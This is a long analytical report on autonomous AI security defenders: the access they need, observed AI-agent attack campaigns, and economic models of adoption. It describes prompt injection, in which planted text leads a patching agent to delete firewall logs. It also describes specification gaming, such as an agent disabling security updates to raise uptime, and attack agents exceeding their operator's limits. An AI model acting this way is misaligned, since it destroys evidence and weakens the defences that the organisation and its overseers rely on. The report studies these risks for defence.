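# Pressure to adopt autonomous AI defenders and the risks of granting them access

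## What autonomous AI defenders do and what access they need

An autonomous AI defender is a program that does security work on an organization's computers without a person approving each step. It might install a software fix, close a false alarm or cut an infected machine off the network. Many newer products build on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Engineers connect the model to tools, data, a memory and a planning routine so that it can take an action, look at the result and choose the next one. Practitioners call a program built this way an AI agent.

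The argument for letting such agents work alone is mostly about speed. In September 2026 ITPro quoted John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, who expected criminals to move toward attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". He pointed to a group that had run a mass exploitation campaign in six hours. Two months later Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reported Google's claim that an AI framework had, with no human involved, used security patches to produce exploits (methods of attacking the flaws that the patches fix). Some writers conclude that defenders should also hand over control to AI. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, called for taking it "off the leash". Many security teams are still working out how far AI may investigate and respond without sign-off on each step, as Gibson (2026) wrote in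 *Security teams can give AI more room to act*.

Software that acts on its own needs privileges, which are permissions that let an account or program read, change or control part of a computer system. Under the usual rule, called least privilege, an account gets only the permissions its task needs. Faster attacks could push organizations to adopt autonomous defenders without justifying broad access for them. The amount of access the work requires is easiest to see by following one flaw, and then one alert, from start to finish.

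### From a disclosed flaw to a repaired machine

Suppose a software company announces a flaw in a program that an organization runs on several hundred machines, and releases a patch the same day. Security staff call this an n-day, a disclosed flaw that has a patch but remains open on every machine that hasn't installed it. (A zero-day is a flaw with no patch.) The organization now needs to install the patch within the time to exploit, which is the time between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. This time is negative if the attack came first.

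The agent first finds the affected machines, so it needs read access to an inventory of devices and their software. Microsoft's Vulnerability Remediation Agent, which was in limited preview as of May 2026, is designed for this stage. It collects data on publicly cataloged flaws, ranks them by severity score, exposure and number of affected devices, and writes step-by-step repair instructions for an administrator. It doesn't install anything itself, and the roles it requires give it read-only access to managed apps, device configurations and security data.

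A good assessment takes more than a severity score. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance for security leaders, also includes whether a working exploit exists, what intelligence reports show about attackers, and how much an attack would disrupt operations. An agent still needs only read access to assess these factors, but it needs that access across more of the organization. To judge disruption, it has to know which machine runs the payroll and which one could go offline without affecting anyone's work.

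The next step is to patch the vulnerability. If another company wrote the software, the agent only has to fetch the fix, which requires permission to reach that company's server. If the organization wrote the software, the agent needs to read the source code and propose a change to it. SC Media's *Harness launches AI agents to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one such product, in which an agent drafts and validates a fix, then opens a pull request, a proposed change that a developer must approve before it is merged. The design relies on keeping permission to propose a change separate from permission to merge it.

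To test the patch, the agent needs to install it and run programs on a machine that resembles the live ones. This permission is powerful but harmless, provided the test machine holds no real data and has no route to the live network.

Deploying a patch usually takes administrator rights, because the installer replaces system files, stops services and restarts machines. Attackers look for accounts that can install software on every machine, because they can use them to install malicious software. An organization can reduce this risk by letting the agent order a separate deployment system to install patches from an approved list, so that the agent never holds administrator rights itself. The agent can still deploy the wrong patch, or deploy one at the wrong time, but it cannot install a program that isn't on the list.

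If the patch breaks something, the agent needs permission to roll it back. That permission can be as dangerous as permission to install. Restoring a whole machine from an earlier copy erases whatever users have saved on it since then and brings back the flaw the patch fixed.

An agent can also end up with permissions that differ from those its task needs. The May 2026 version of Microsoft's vulnerability agent ran by default under the identity of the administrator who set it up. The task required read access, but the administrator's account determined the most the agent could do. When someone renewed the agent's authorization, it took on that person's credentials.

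### From an alert to a disabled account

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each machine that records activity and can block programs or isolate the machine. EDR and similar tools usually produce more alerts than staff can investigate properly. One example is an alert for a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts, followed by signs that one of the accounts has been compromised.

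An agent must first read the sign-in records and any other relevant data. For identity alerts like this one, Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent needs two read permissions and one called "Alerts (manage)". For emails that staff report as suspicious, it also needs to read the message content. The agent then reaches a verdict without step-by-step human input. If it judges the alert malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. If it judges the alert false, it marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it.

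The "Alerts (manage)" permission is risky even though using it changes nothing on any machine. Analysts work from the queue of open alerts, so if an agent wrongly resolves a real alert, they no longer see the attack. The agent records its reasoning for each verdict, but that helps only if someone goes back to read it.

Containing the attack takes stronger permissions. A program with the Machine.Isolate permission can isolate a machine through Microsoft's interface with a single web request. The interface accepts up to 100 such requests a minute and 1,500 an hour, so a faulty agent with this permission across a large company could cut off 1,500 machines in its first hour. An agent can be allowed to read data without being allowed to isolate machines. The setup guide for Swimlane's *Microsoft Defender* connector, which links Defender to other security software, lists the rights to read alerts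 and machine data separately from the rights to isolate machines or quarantine files.

Disabling the stolen account requires even more access. In many Windows networks, servers called domain controllers hold the directory of all accounts and check each sign-in. By default, Microsoft's identity protection product disables accounts through the domain controller's LocalSystem account, which has nearly unlimited control over that server and so, in practice, over the directory. The software that decides to disable an account doesn't need this control itself, because it sends an order to a component that has it. Anyone who could forge or influence that order could also act through that component.

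Software already does all this without human approval. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption isolates devices and disables users during an attack, using an ensemble of specialized models (decision trees, neural networks, small language models) rather than one general agent. Microsoft reports 99% or higher confidence in these containment actions, based on its own production data. This figure refers to precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks, not the share of attacks that the product catches. At exactly 99%, 10,000 detections would include about 100 false ones. Security staff can undo every action, but a mistaken one may still harm a company before they do, for example by taking its order system offline.

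Organizations without the staff for this work often hire outsiders. Managed detection and response (MDR) is a service in which an outside team watches a client's systems and acts on them. A managed service provider runs a client's IT or security remotely, usually with administrator access. Both arrangements give the permissions described here to another company and to any agents it uses.

### Four levels of autonomy

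An agent can advise, leaving every action to people. It can prepare an action and carry it out once someone approves. It can act without asking, within limits people set beforehand on which actions it may take and on which machines. Or it can act freely, choosing any action its permissions allow in pursuit of a goal.

Real products mix these levels. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* says customers can require approval before the software removes any malicious file, only those in core folders such as the Windows directory, or only those outside temporary folders. When approval covers all files, the software treats a request as refused if nobody answers it within seven days. Under full automation, the software removes whatever it has judged malicious and lists it afterward. Microsoft recommends full automation and reports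 that customers who used it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed. Those customers chose their own settings, so other differences between customers may explain part of the gap. The figure also doesn't measure how often the software deleted harmless files.

Settings that include human approval do not always require it for every action. As of June 2026, Microsoft's automatic attack disruption could act without manual approval on device groups set to the semi-automatic level, unless the customer excluded them.

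Researchers divide the scale differently. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels, from a model that gives one fixed answer per request to a system that plans, acts and learns continuously. It rates the top level as very high risk and hard to audit. The levels measure how much a system directs itself, not what permissions it has, so an agent's level is not enough to tell how much damage it could do. Microsoft's vulnerability agent only advised but ran under an administrator's account, while the triage agent acts without approval but can change little besides alerts.

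### Read access and write access

An agent with write access can delete files, stop services or lock out users. This damage tends to be visible and is sometimes reversible, as when an organization restores a deleted file from a backup. An agent with read access can leak data, and the organization has no way to recall files once they have been copied. The data a defender reads is unusually sensitive because it includes private email, system logs and an up-to-date list of unpatched machines.

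AI also makes the information gained from reading a network more valuable. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which a security team gives a model fairly broad permissions to study its own network. The model links a harmless-looking misconfiguration, some excessive permissions and a minor software flaw into a route for taking over the system. The output would be as useful to an intruder who obtained it as it is to the team.

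Reading carries a second risk that older software mostly escaped, because whatever a language model reads can change what it does next.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text planted in data that an AI agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. People usually explain it by comparing it to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it can never mistake one for the other. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models can't be fixed this way. A model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.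 Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but these measures only make an attack less likely and don't rule it out.

He proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted, privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. On this view, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

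*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with cyber security agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), gives a hypothetical example. An organization has an agent that installs patches on company devices and has broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch to all machines and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, which destroys evidence, because firewall logs record which connections the network allowed or refused. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent does not check this, and its permissions allow the deletion.

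The attack worked because the agent could delete logs, which patching does not require, and because it took orders from someone with no right to give them. Checking who was asking would have stopped this insider, but not an outsider who hid the same sentence in a patch's release notes, because the agent would read it while working on a legitimate request. Security researchers call the outsider's attack indirect prompt injection. Removing the agent's permission to delete logs would prevent both attacks.

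Defenders are especially exposed to hostile text. A scheduling assistant may encounter it occasionally, but a triage agent's job is to read phishing emails, suspicious files and logs of attackers' activity. David C quotes a rule under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. Applied strictly, the rule would leave an agent that reads phishing emails with almost no privileges.

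### Error, misuse and unauthorized shortcuts

Missing firewall logs could have causes other than a malicious insider. The agent might have mistaken them for leftover installation files and deleted them. Or its operators might have told it to keep disk space free, and deleting large logs was the quickest way to do so.

An agent that misjudges a file has made an error. Language models make mistakes and produce plausible falsehoods, and the narrower models used in attack disruption produce false positives. Better models and testing reduce errors, and a reliable undo limits the damage. A low average error rate is less reassuring against misuse, because an adversary will look for the one request that works. An agent can also pursue its assigned task by a method that nobody authorized, such as deleting logs to free disk space, even when there is no adversary and it has every fact right. Researchers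 call this specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a patching example, in which an agent told to maximize a system's uptime disables security updates because they cause restarts.

In practice the three can be hard to tell apart, because the action log may show only that the agent, under its own trusted identity, did something its permissions allowed. Removing a permission protects against all three. An agent that cannot change update settings will not disable updates by mistake, on an attacker's instruction or to improve its uptime. But removing permissions can also slow the agent down, since an agent with no authority to deploy patches on live machines has to wait for a person to do it.

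## What observed attacks show about the time defenders have

How much that wait matters depends on how fast attackers move. Most public evidence on their speed comes from security companies, which see attacks when they investigate break-ins for clients or monitor internet traffic. For example, Google's Threat Intelligence Group and its incident response unit, Mandiant, publish a regular report on how attackers use AI. In the editions from May, September and November 2026, attackers leave more of the work to AI each time.

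### Google's reports from May to November 2026

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google's analysts believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular system administration tool. The attackers still needed a valid username and password. They planned to use the exploit on many targets at once, but Google alerted the tool's developer and wrote that its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented its use". The attackers' own mistakes probably also interfered with their plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

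Google inferred with high confidence that the criminals had used AI, because the exploit's code had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. If Google is right, AI helped them find and exploit an unknown flaw, but the case doesn't show how quickly they did so.

In September Google reported that a group, probably after money, had broken into an organization's cloud systems and then assembled a set of AI agents from a coding chatbot and some written instructions. The agents collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. They fixed their own errors without an operator, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own network addresses. ITPro reported that the six hours included planning and building the campaign as well as running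 it, so an attack of that length can start after the evening shift leaves and finish before the morning shift arrives.

Riley noted that Google had not, at that point, seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline on real targets. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) then reported one. Analysts had found a program called exploit_agent on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. The program uses several language models to compare popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identifies the flaw that a patch fixes, it writes an exploit and launches it. The same server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

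Accounts differ on how much of this happened without people. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, wrote that AI ran every stage of the attack without a human. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes a narrower statement from Google that covers only finding and exploiting flaws. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the automation extended to gaining unauthorized access to organizations. In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer science professor at Queensland University of Technology, described a system "set up" to go from a published fix to an attempted break-in.

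The narrower reading seems safer. Someone had to install exploit_agent and give it access to the models, and a comment in its settings file labels it a pilot. The server also held ordinary password-guessing scripts, which may account for some of the stolen data. Even on the narrower reading, an attacker had automated the work of figuring out what flaw a patch fixed and how to exploit it, which used to give defenders some time after the patch came out.

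Google's analysts think attackers may gain more from exploiting flaws that already have patches, called n-days, than from hunting zero-days, because they can use the patch to find the flaw. If so, much of the new danger comes from n-days, which an organization can protect itself against by installing the patch before it is attacked.

### The PaperCut attacks

The most detailed timings come from attacks on PaperCut, a program that organizations use to manage and charge for printing. Two flaws in the program, used together, let an outsider run commands on the print server without logging in. *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026), from the security company Huntress, describes early break-ins at two of the company's clients. GreyNoise, which runs sensors to attract and study attackers, reconstructed a later mass campaign.

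| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Could a patch have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2026 | Attackers break into the first client's server | No. None existed |
| August 27 | PaperCut releases emergency patches for versions 25 and 26. Attackers break into a second client's server, which runs version 24 | No. Version 24 had no patch until August 28 |
| August 31, 18:39 | The mass campaign's operator breaks into a first real target, in Australia | Yes, on versions 24 to 26 |
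| August 31, about 21:00 | The operator gains full control of that target's account directory | Yes, on versions 24 to 26 |
| September 1, 08:30 | AI agents start the mass campaign and break into 11 organizations in 26 seconds | Yes, on versions 24 to 26 |

The operator of the mass campaign reached the first victim just under four hours after starting with an empty workspace at 14:44 on August 31. Hundreds of AI agents then carried out most of the campaign, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside OpenAI's Codex software. Over two days they broke into at least 440 print servers. GreyNoise identified 395 of the affected organizations, in 48 countries.

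The agents went on to gain full control of the account directory, known as domain administrator access, at only 12 organizations, a small share of those they had broken into. This took between 5 and 144 minutes. According to GreyNoise, the operator hadn't followed up on every break-in, so the number might have grown with more time. Some of the 12 had never fixed two flaws cataloged in 2021. At others, PaperCut was running on the domain controller or under a domain administrator's account, so the attacker got those rights along with the print server. An AI defender running under such an account would give the same rights to an attacker who took it over.

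People still had some role in this campaign. Early on, the software stopped and prompted the operator for permission to continue. The operator also told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but GreyNoise counted 20 compromised servers in eight of them. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents went beyond their instructions.

SC Media reported that a second security firm, Blackpoint Cyber, had separately observed the same campaign and recovered some of the attacker's files. In *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, Blackpoint's analysts judged that the underlying techniques were familiar and that AI's contribution was to make them repeatable across hundreds of targets. At at least one site, an ordinary web firewall, which filters requests before they reach a server, blocked the attacker.

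### What a time to exploit of minus seven days means

Mandiant's figure is the average time to exploit for the exploited flaws that analysts tracked in a year. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the averages as 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. Google's *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report based on Mandiant's investigations, interprets the latest figure to mean that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch is out.

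A few very early attacks can pull an average far down, so a negative average doesn't mean that patching has become pointless. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, eight of them 10 days after the patch and two of them 75 days before it. The average is minus 7 days, even though defenders had 10 days to patch eight of the ten flaws. Mandiant's mean could come from a mixture like this or from a year in which nearly every attack came about a week before the patch, and patching would be much more useful in the first case.

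The average also leaves out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are the majority and put no one under time pressure. The average can fall even if attackers get no faster, because investigators who get better at finding old break-ins will date the first known attack earlier.

Most importantly for a single organization, the measure records the first attack anywhere. PaperCut's time to exploit was minus one day, because Huntress found an attack on August 26 and the first patches came on August 27. But the mass campaign started on September 1, so any of its victims running version 25 or 26 had about five days to install a patch, and any running version 24 had about four.

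The figures are weak evidence about AI's effect. Most of the fall from 63 days had happened by 2024, and the 2025 estimate predates all the agent-run attacks described here, so attackers had learned to move early without autonomous agents.

### Patching faster and containing faster

The case for fast patching and the case for fast containment need different evidence, because even a fast patch cannot stop an attack that comes before it. Arguments for autonomous defenders often treat both as a single problem of speed.

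Fast patching protects against n-days and against later waves of zero-day attacks that come after a patch is released. In the PaperCut case, researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure, as Riley reported, and the criminal campaign reached its first victim on the fourth day. Monthly patching would have been too slow, but an organization could have patched in time if software prepared the patch and an administrator approved it within an hour or two. Attackers with a tool like exploit_agent could shorten the time between disclosure and attack further, possibly to hours. Until they do so regularly, human approval adds little delay compared with a slow process for testing and scheduling patches.

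Patching in a hurry can also cause problems. PaperCut issued three emergency releases by September 1. The third repaired a broken login method and restored support for older database software, so the earlier ones had probably caused some trouble. An agent that installed the first release everywhere on the day it came out would have closed the flaw, but it might also have locked some staff out of the system.

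Minutes matter in fast containment, which means cutting off an attacker who is already inside. In the fastest PaperCut attack, an analyst would have had five minutes to notice an alert, understand it and isolate the server, which few teams can do at three in the morning. In the slowest, the analyst would have had more than two hours.

The speed of these attacks is a good argument for letting software isolate a print server without human approval. If the software is wrong, staff can't print until someone undoes the mistake. The argument is weaker for a server that holds a hospital's records, because isolating it by mistake could do more harm than waiting for approval. Isolating either server doesn't require giving the software permission to install programs, change accounts or delete logs.

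Neither faster patching nor faster containment works against every attack. Nearly half of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations that Huntress tracks ran version 23 or older, for which no patch existed when Huntress published its findings. Huntress advised all customers, including those who could patch, to take the server off the public internet, which any administrator can do without AI. Google reports that espionage groups often break into routers and virtual private network devices, which typically lack EDR. A defender that relies on EDR data wouldn't detect an intruder there and so couldn't contain the attack, however much authority it had to respond.

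### Finding flaws and exploiting them

AI could shorten the time defenders have by finding more unknown flaws or by turning known flaws into exploits faster. The most discussed model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, and limited to vetted defenders under a program called Project Glasswing. The security company Brinqa says the model can find zero-days and combine them into attacks on its own, work that used to take elite researchers.

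If Brinqa's description is right, a model like Mythos could make attackers better at both writing exploits and finding vulnerabilities. Better exploit-writing mostly shortens the time between a patch and an attack, which strengthens the case for patching quickly. The case for fast containment also grows stronger, because better discovery could produce more zero-days, which patching can't stop.

The PaperCut campaign suggests that attackers don't need a model this strong. Its operator used a DeepSeek model with public hacking tools, and GreyNoise concluded that the safeguards on American models had not kept attackers from using AI. The capabilities of a restricted model in April indicate what criminals may be able to do later, not what they are doing now.

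Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year that it has seen over the past five years. Otto reported that the monthly number rose in 2026, from an average of about 8 the year before to 11, and then to 22 in August. That is a steep increase, but 22 is one month's figure, and Google warns that its data covers only detected and disclosed cases. The counts also don't show how many of the exploits involved AI.

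Discovery of flaws has grown faster than exploitation in some other data. The security company Rapid7 found that disclosures of serious flaws had doubled in a year to 8,539, while newly exploited flaws had risen by up to 40% (Cyber Daily, *AI-driven disclosures are collapsing the window for defenders to patch vulnerabilities*, 2026). The gap is wider for Microsoft products. Hibbert (2026), an executive at Brinqa, described the pattern since April as "record discovery, flat exploitation". He counted a record 966 flaws in Microsoft's September patches, and attackers were actively exploiting two of the zero-days among them.

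A security team facing 966 patches in one month has good reason to want automation even if attacks haven't increased. But it most needs help deciding which few to install first, and an agent can give that help with read access.

### How companies find and select these cases

Almost everyone quoted so far works for a company that sells security products or services. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the company's November findings and also promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses AI to find and patch flaws. As Mancini (2026) reported in *The Hill*, John Hultquist said in the same announcement that "we will have to embrace agentic defense".

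The companies' commercial interest doesn't make their findings wrong. GreyNoise and Blackpoint are separate companies, and their accounts of the PaperCut campaign broadly agree. The FBI, which has no product to sell, warned on November 13 that attackers had been using an AI tool called ARTEX against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. The commercial interest matters more when faster attacks are given as a reason to buy an autonomous defender. Evidence that attacks are getting faster doesn't show that a particular product would stop them, or that it needs broad privileges to do so.

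Selection bias is a harder problem. Google learned about exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed, and GreyNoise had been watching the PaperCut attacker's network address since early July. Such reports are less likely to include careful attackers, which makes the threat look smaller than it is, or attacks that failed quickly, which makes AI agents look more effective than they are. Nobody knows how many agent-run attacks were attempted, so these cases can show that an attack can take only minutes, but not how often an organization should expect one.

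Failures do occasionally become visible. After the developers of PHP, a widely used programming language, patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. Fake exploits add to defenders' work because defenders decide what to patch first partly by whether a working exploit exists. An agent that believed such claims without checking them would rush out patches it could have tested properly.

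The attacks that Google studied were also noisy. Markovic quotes Google's judgment that the tools currently "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in traffic and code that make them easier to detect. Google expects them to become stealthier as models improve. For now, a fairly simple program might be enough to recognize an attack. The noise doesn't slow the attack, though, so a person or a program still has to respond in time.

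### Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

In a 2026 expert consultation, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged that attackers would have the advantage in the near term. The PaperCut case shows why this is plausible. An attacker can try an exploit on hundreds of servers and lose little if it crashes some or fails on most, but a defender has to find every affected machine, test the patch and avoid interrupting anyone's work. When AI reduces the technical work for both sides, the attacker can benefit almost immediately, while the defender still has to deal with maintenance schedules and old machines.

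Some argue that the advantage should shift to defenders in the long run. A software developer can run the same AI tools that attackers use on a program before releasing it, with full access to the source code, and fix the flaws they find. An attacker then has to find a flaw that the developer's tools missed. Each fix also protects every customer who installs it, so there should be fewer easy flaws over time. Google says it already uses one AI system, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them.

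The optimistic argument is open to doubt because developers keep writing new code, which brings new flaws. Fixes also help only the customers who receive them, and the many PaperCut servers on versions without a patch show how long old software stays in use. The increase in disclosed flaws during 2026 fits the optimistic argument, since developers must know about flaws to fix them, but the disclosures also give attackers more patches to study in the meantime.

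The long-run argument is also mainly about developers. Its benefits come from AI that reads source code and proposes fixes before a product ships, which doesn't require administrator rights on customers' live machines. The near-term disadvantage pushes customers toward autonomous defenders, and the best-documented part of that disadvantage is the few minutes between a break-in and the loss of the whole network.

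## What economic models predict about adoption and shared risk

Faster attacks make a tool that can respond in minutes more valuable. A company deciding whether to buy one also has to consider the price, the losses it would prevent and what connected companies are doing. Economists have modeled this kind of decision for more than twenty years. Most of their models assume that protection may cost too much but can't itself cause a loss. An autonomous defender with administrator rights can cause one, and including that possibility in the models changes several of their predictions.

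### How much a single company should spend

Much of the field builds on *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). In its model, a company's expected loss is the probability of an attack, times the probability v that the attack succeeds, times the damage. Spending z on security lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v). The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by a dollar.

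*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for S, the probability of a breach. S must stay at zero for a system that nobody can breach, equal the system's original vulnerability if the company spends nothing, and fall with each extra dollar spent, but by less than with the dollar before.

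The best-known result is that a company should spend at most 1/e of its expected loss, or about 37%. The three conditions aren't enough to guarantee this limit. Gordon and Loeb showed it for two families of functions, v/(az+1)^b and v^(az+1), where a and b are positive numbers that describe how well spending works. In the first family, the maximum share is 25% when b is 1 and 30% when b is 2, and it approaches 1/e as b grows. The second family can reach 1/e exactly.

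Other functions that meet the same conditions break the 37% bound. If each dollar removes about $1.10 of expected loss until almost none is left, with returns falling only slightly, the company should spend about 90% of its expected loss. Security that a company must buy as a package can work like this, so the 37% figure is a poor guide to what an autonomous defender is worth.

The model also shows that a worse threat doesn't always justify more spending. In the second family, if a is 0.01 per thousand dollars and the probability of an attack times its damage is $1 million, a company should spend about $179,000 when half of attacks succeed. When 90% succeed, it should spend nothing, because the first dollar saves only 95 cents. AI that makes attacks more frequent raises the return on every dollar of protection, but AI that makes each attack more likely to succeed can lower it.

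Callegaro and colleagues model attacks that come in bursts, with each attack raising the chance of another soon after. In their numerical tests, a company that adjusted its spending as attacks arrived did better than one with a fixed plan. This supports responding quickly, although they assume, for lack of data, that breaches during a burst do no more damage than others. Neither model includes how much access the protection needs or what happens to other companies.

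### When one company's security depends on another's

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied companies that can harm each other by leaving themselves unprotected. In their main example, an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Computer networks have a similar problem, because an intruder who enters through one machine can often reach the rest.

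In the two-company version, each company decides whether to pay c for protection. An unprotected company suffers a direct breach with probability p, and protection reduces this to zero. An unprotected neighbor also passes on a breach with probability q, which the company's own protection can't stop. Any breach costs the company L, and a second one adds no further loss.

If its neighbor invests in protection, a company can either pay c to protect itself or face an expected loss of pL. It should invest when c is below pL. If the neighbor doesn't invest, a company that pays c still expects to lose qL. Without protection, it expects to lose pL + (1−p)qL, where the factor (1−p) avoids counting the loss twice if both breaches happen. The company should then invest only when c is below p(1−q)L. This threshold is lower because protection is worth less to a company that may be breached through its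 neighbor anyway.

An invented example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, shows what happens between the two thresholds. It is one of Kunreuther and Heal's examples with only the cost changed, from 185 to 190. L is 1,000, p is 0.2 and q is 0.1, so the thresholds are 180 and 200. The company's expected costs are as follows.

| | Neighbor invests | Neighbor doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| Company invests | 190 | 290 |
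| Company doesn't invest | 200 | 280 |

Each company does best by matching the other's choice, so the game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither company can gain by changing only its own choice. Each company pays 190 if both invest and expects to lose 280 if neither does. Paying each company slightly more than 10 to invest would be enough to move them to the better outcome.

If AI raises p to 0.3 and q to 0.15, the thresholds become 255 and 300. Both are above the cost of 190, so investing is the better choice whatever the neighbor does. This is the simplest form of the pressure to adopt, and it depends on AI making direct breaches more likely without making spread too much more likely. If q had risen above about 0.37, the lower threshold would have fallen below 190 and both equilibria would have remained.

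The pressure to buy protection also weakens as more companies connect. In Kunreuther and Heal's computer network case, a company connected to n−1 unprotected companies should invest only if the cost c is below p(1−q)^(n−1)L. With the higher AI-era probabilities, this threshold is 255 for two companies, 217 for three and 184 for four. Under the same threat, a cost between 184 and 255 would lead two companies to buy protection but could leave four without it. The threshold approaches zero as the number of companies grows.

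### A defender that can fail

The game so far assumes that protection is safe. Suppose the autonomous defender has a 10% chance of causing the loss L itself, perhaps because an attacker takes it over or because it wipes the wrong machines. This adds an expected loss of 100, which raises the defender's effective cost to 290. Since 290 lies between 255 and 300, the game again has both equilibria.

This calculation adds losses from the defender's failures to other losses, but Kunreuther and Heal count only one loss however many breaches occur. Applied throughout, their rule changes the thresholds to (p−f)(1−q)L and (p−f)L, where f is the probability that the defender fails. These equal 170 and 200, so the purchase price of 190 again falls between them.

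| Situation | Invest whatever the neighbor does if cost is below | Invest only if the neighbor does, up to | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threat | 180 | 200 | 190 | Two equilibria |
| AI raises the threat | 255 | 300 | 190 | Both invest |
| Defender fails 10% of the time | 255 | 300 | 290 | Two equilibria |
| Defender fails 5% of the time | 255 | 300 | 240 | Both invest |
| Defender fails 12% of the time | 255 | 300 | 310 | Neither invests |

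The result is sensitive to f, which depends partly on the defender's privileges. If least privilege cut the failure rate from 10% to 5% without weakening protection, adoption would become more attractive, and each company would adopt regardless of what the other did.

Narrow permissions may also make a defender less effective. If the attacks missed by the restricted agent left a 5% chance of a direct breach, the company would gain nothing from the lower failure rate. A company looking only at its own losses benefits from broader access if that access prevents more breaches than it causes. Neither the game nor a higher p alone is enough to determine which is more common.

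A failed defender can also harm other companies, for example, if an attacker takes over an agent and uses its credentials to enter a supplier's network. Let s be the probability that the defender fails and the failure reaches the neighbor. The first company exposes its neighbor to an expected loss of qL before it adopts and sL afterward. For a neighbor that has already adopted and is otherwise unharmed, the external benefit of the first company's adoption is therefore (q−s)L.

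With q at 0.15 and s at 0.05, the neighbor gains 100. The neighbor loses when s exceeds q. That can't happen in the main example, because s can't exceed the defender's 10% failure rate, and ordinary breaches spread 15% of the time. It could happen between companies that have little contact apart from their security tools. If q were 0.01 and s were 0.04, one company's adoption would leave the other 30 worse off. A company with the 10% failure rate gains at most 10 from adopting, so it might adopt even though the two companies together end up worse off.

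### Free riding and attackers who choose their targets

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) describes three ways security can depend on several parties' efforts. Sometimes the total effort matters, as when companies pool reports of suspicious traffic. The party with the most to gain relative to its costs then does the work, and the others free ride on it. Sometimes the least careful party determines everyone's security, so nobody benefits from doing more than that party does. Sometimes only the best effort matters. If one company finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, every customer is safer, so most customers can wait for someone else to look.

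Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, proved a related result for companies linked in a network. The two Federal Reserve economists, writing in their own names, assume that a break-in can spread along every path of connections and that each company chooses how much to spend on prevention. Each company considers harm that spreads through the network and returns to it, but ignores harm to others. It therefore spends too little, and the shortfall grows with the number of other companies that a break-in at that company can reach, directly or through intermediaries.

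A managed service provider is an extreme case. Suppose a break-in at the provider can spread to nine clients through links of strength 0.1, but a break-in at a client can't spread. Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, the provider chooses about 53% of the prevention that would be best for all ten companies. The clients don't underinvest, because they can't infect anyone.

Nagaraj and Lee disagree with Kunreuther and Heal about the remedy. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each company makes the same choice whatever its neighbors do, so a trade association has no better equilibrium to guide companies toward. Only a required minimum or fewer connections closes the gap. They disagree because their models combine losses differently. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each extra source of risk adds to a company's expected loss in full. If Kunreuther and Heal assumed the same, a company would invest whenever c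 was below pL, and their second equilibrium would disappear. Kunreuther and Heal's assumption suits an attack that destroys everything the first time, while Nagaraj and Lee's is closer to separate thefts of different data.

The underinvestment theorem doesn't capture a tradeoff that autonomous defenders create. Nagaraj and Lee combine patching and least privilege into a single measure of prevention. Giving an agent administrator rights on every machine can speed up patching but weakens least privilege, and their measure can't show whether the company ends up safer. They also chose their numbers for illustration and didn't fit them to data.

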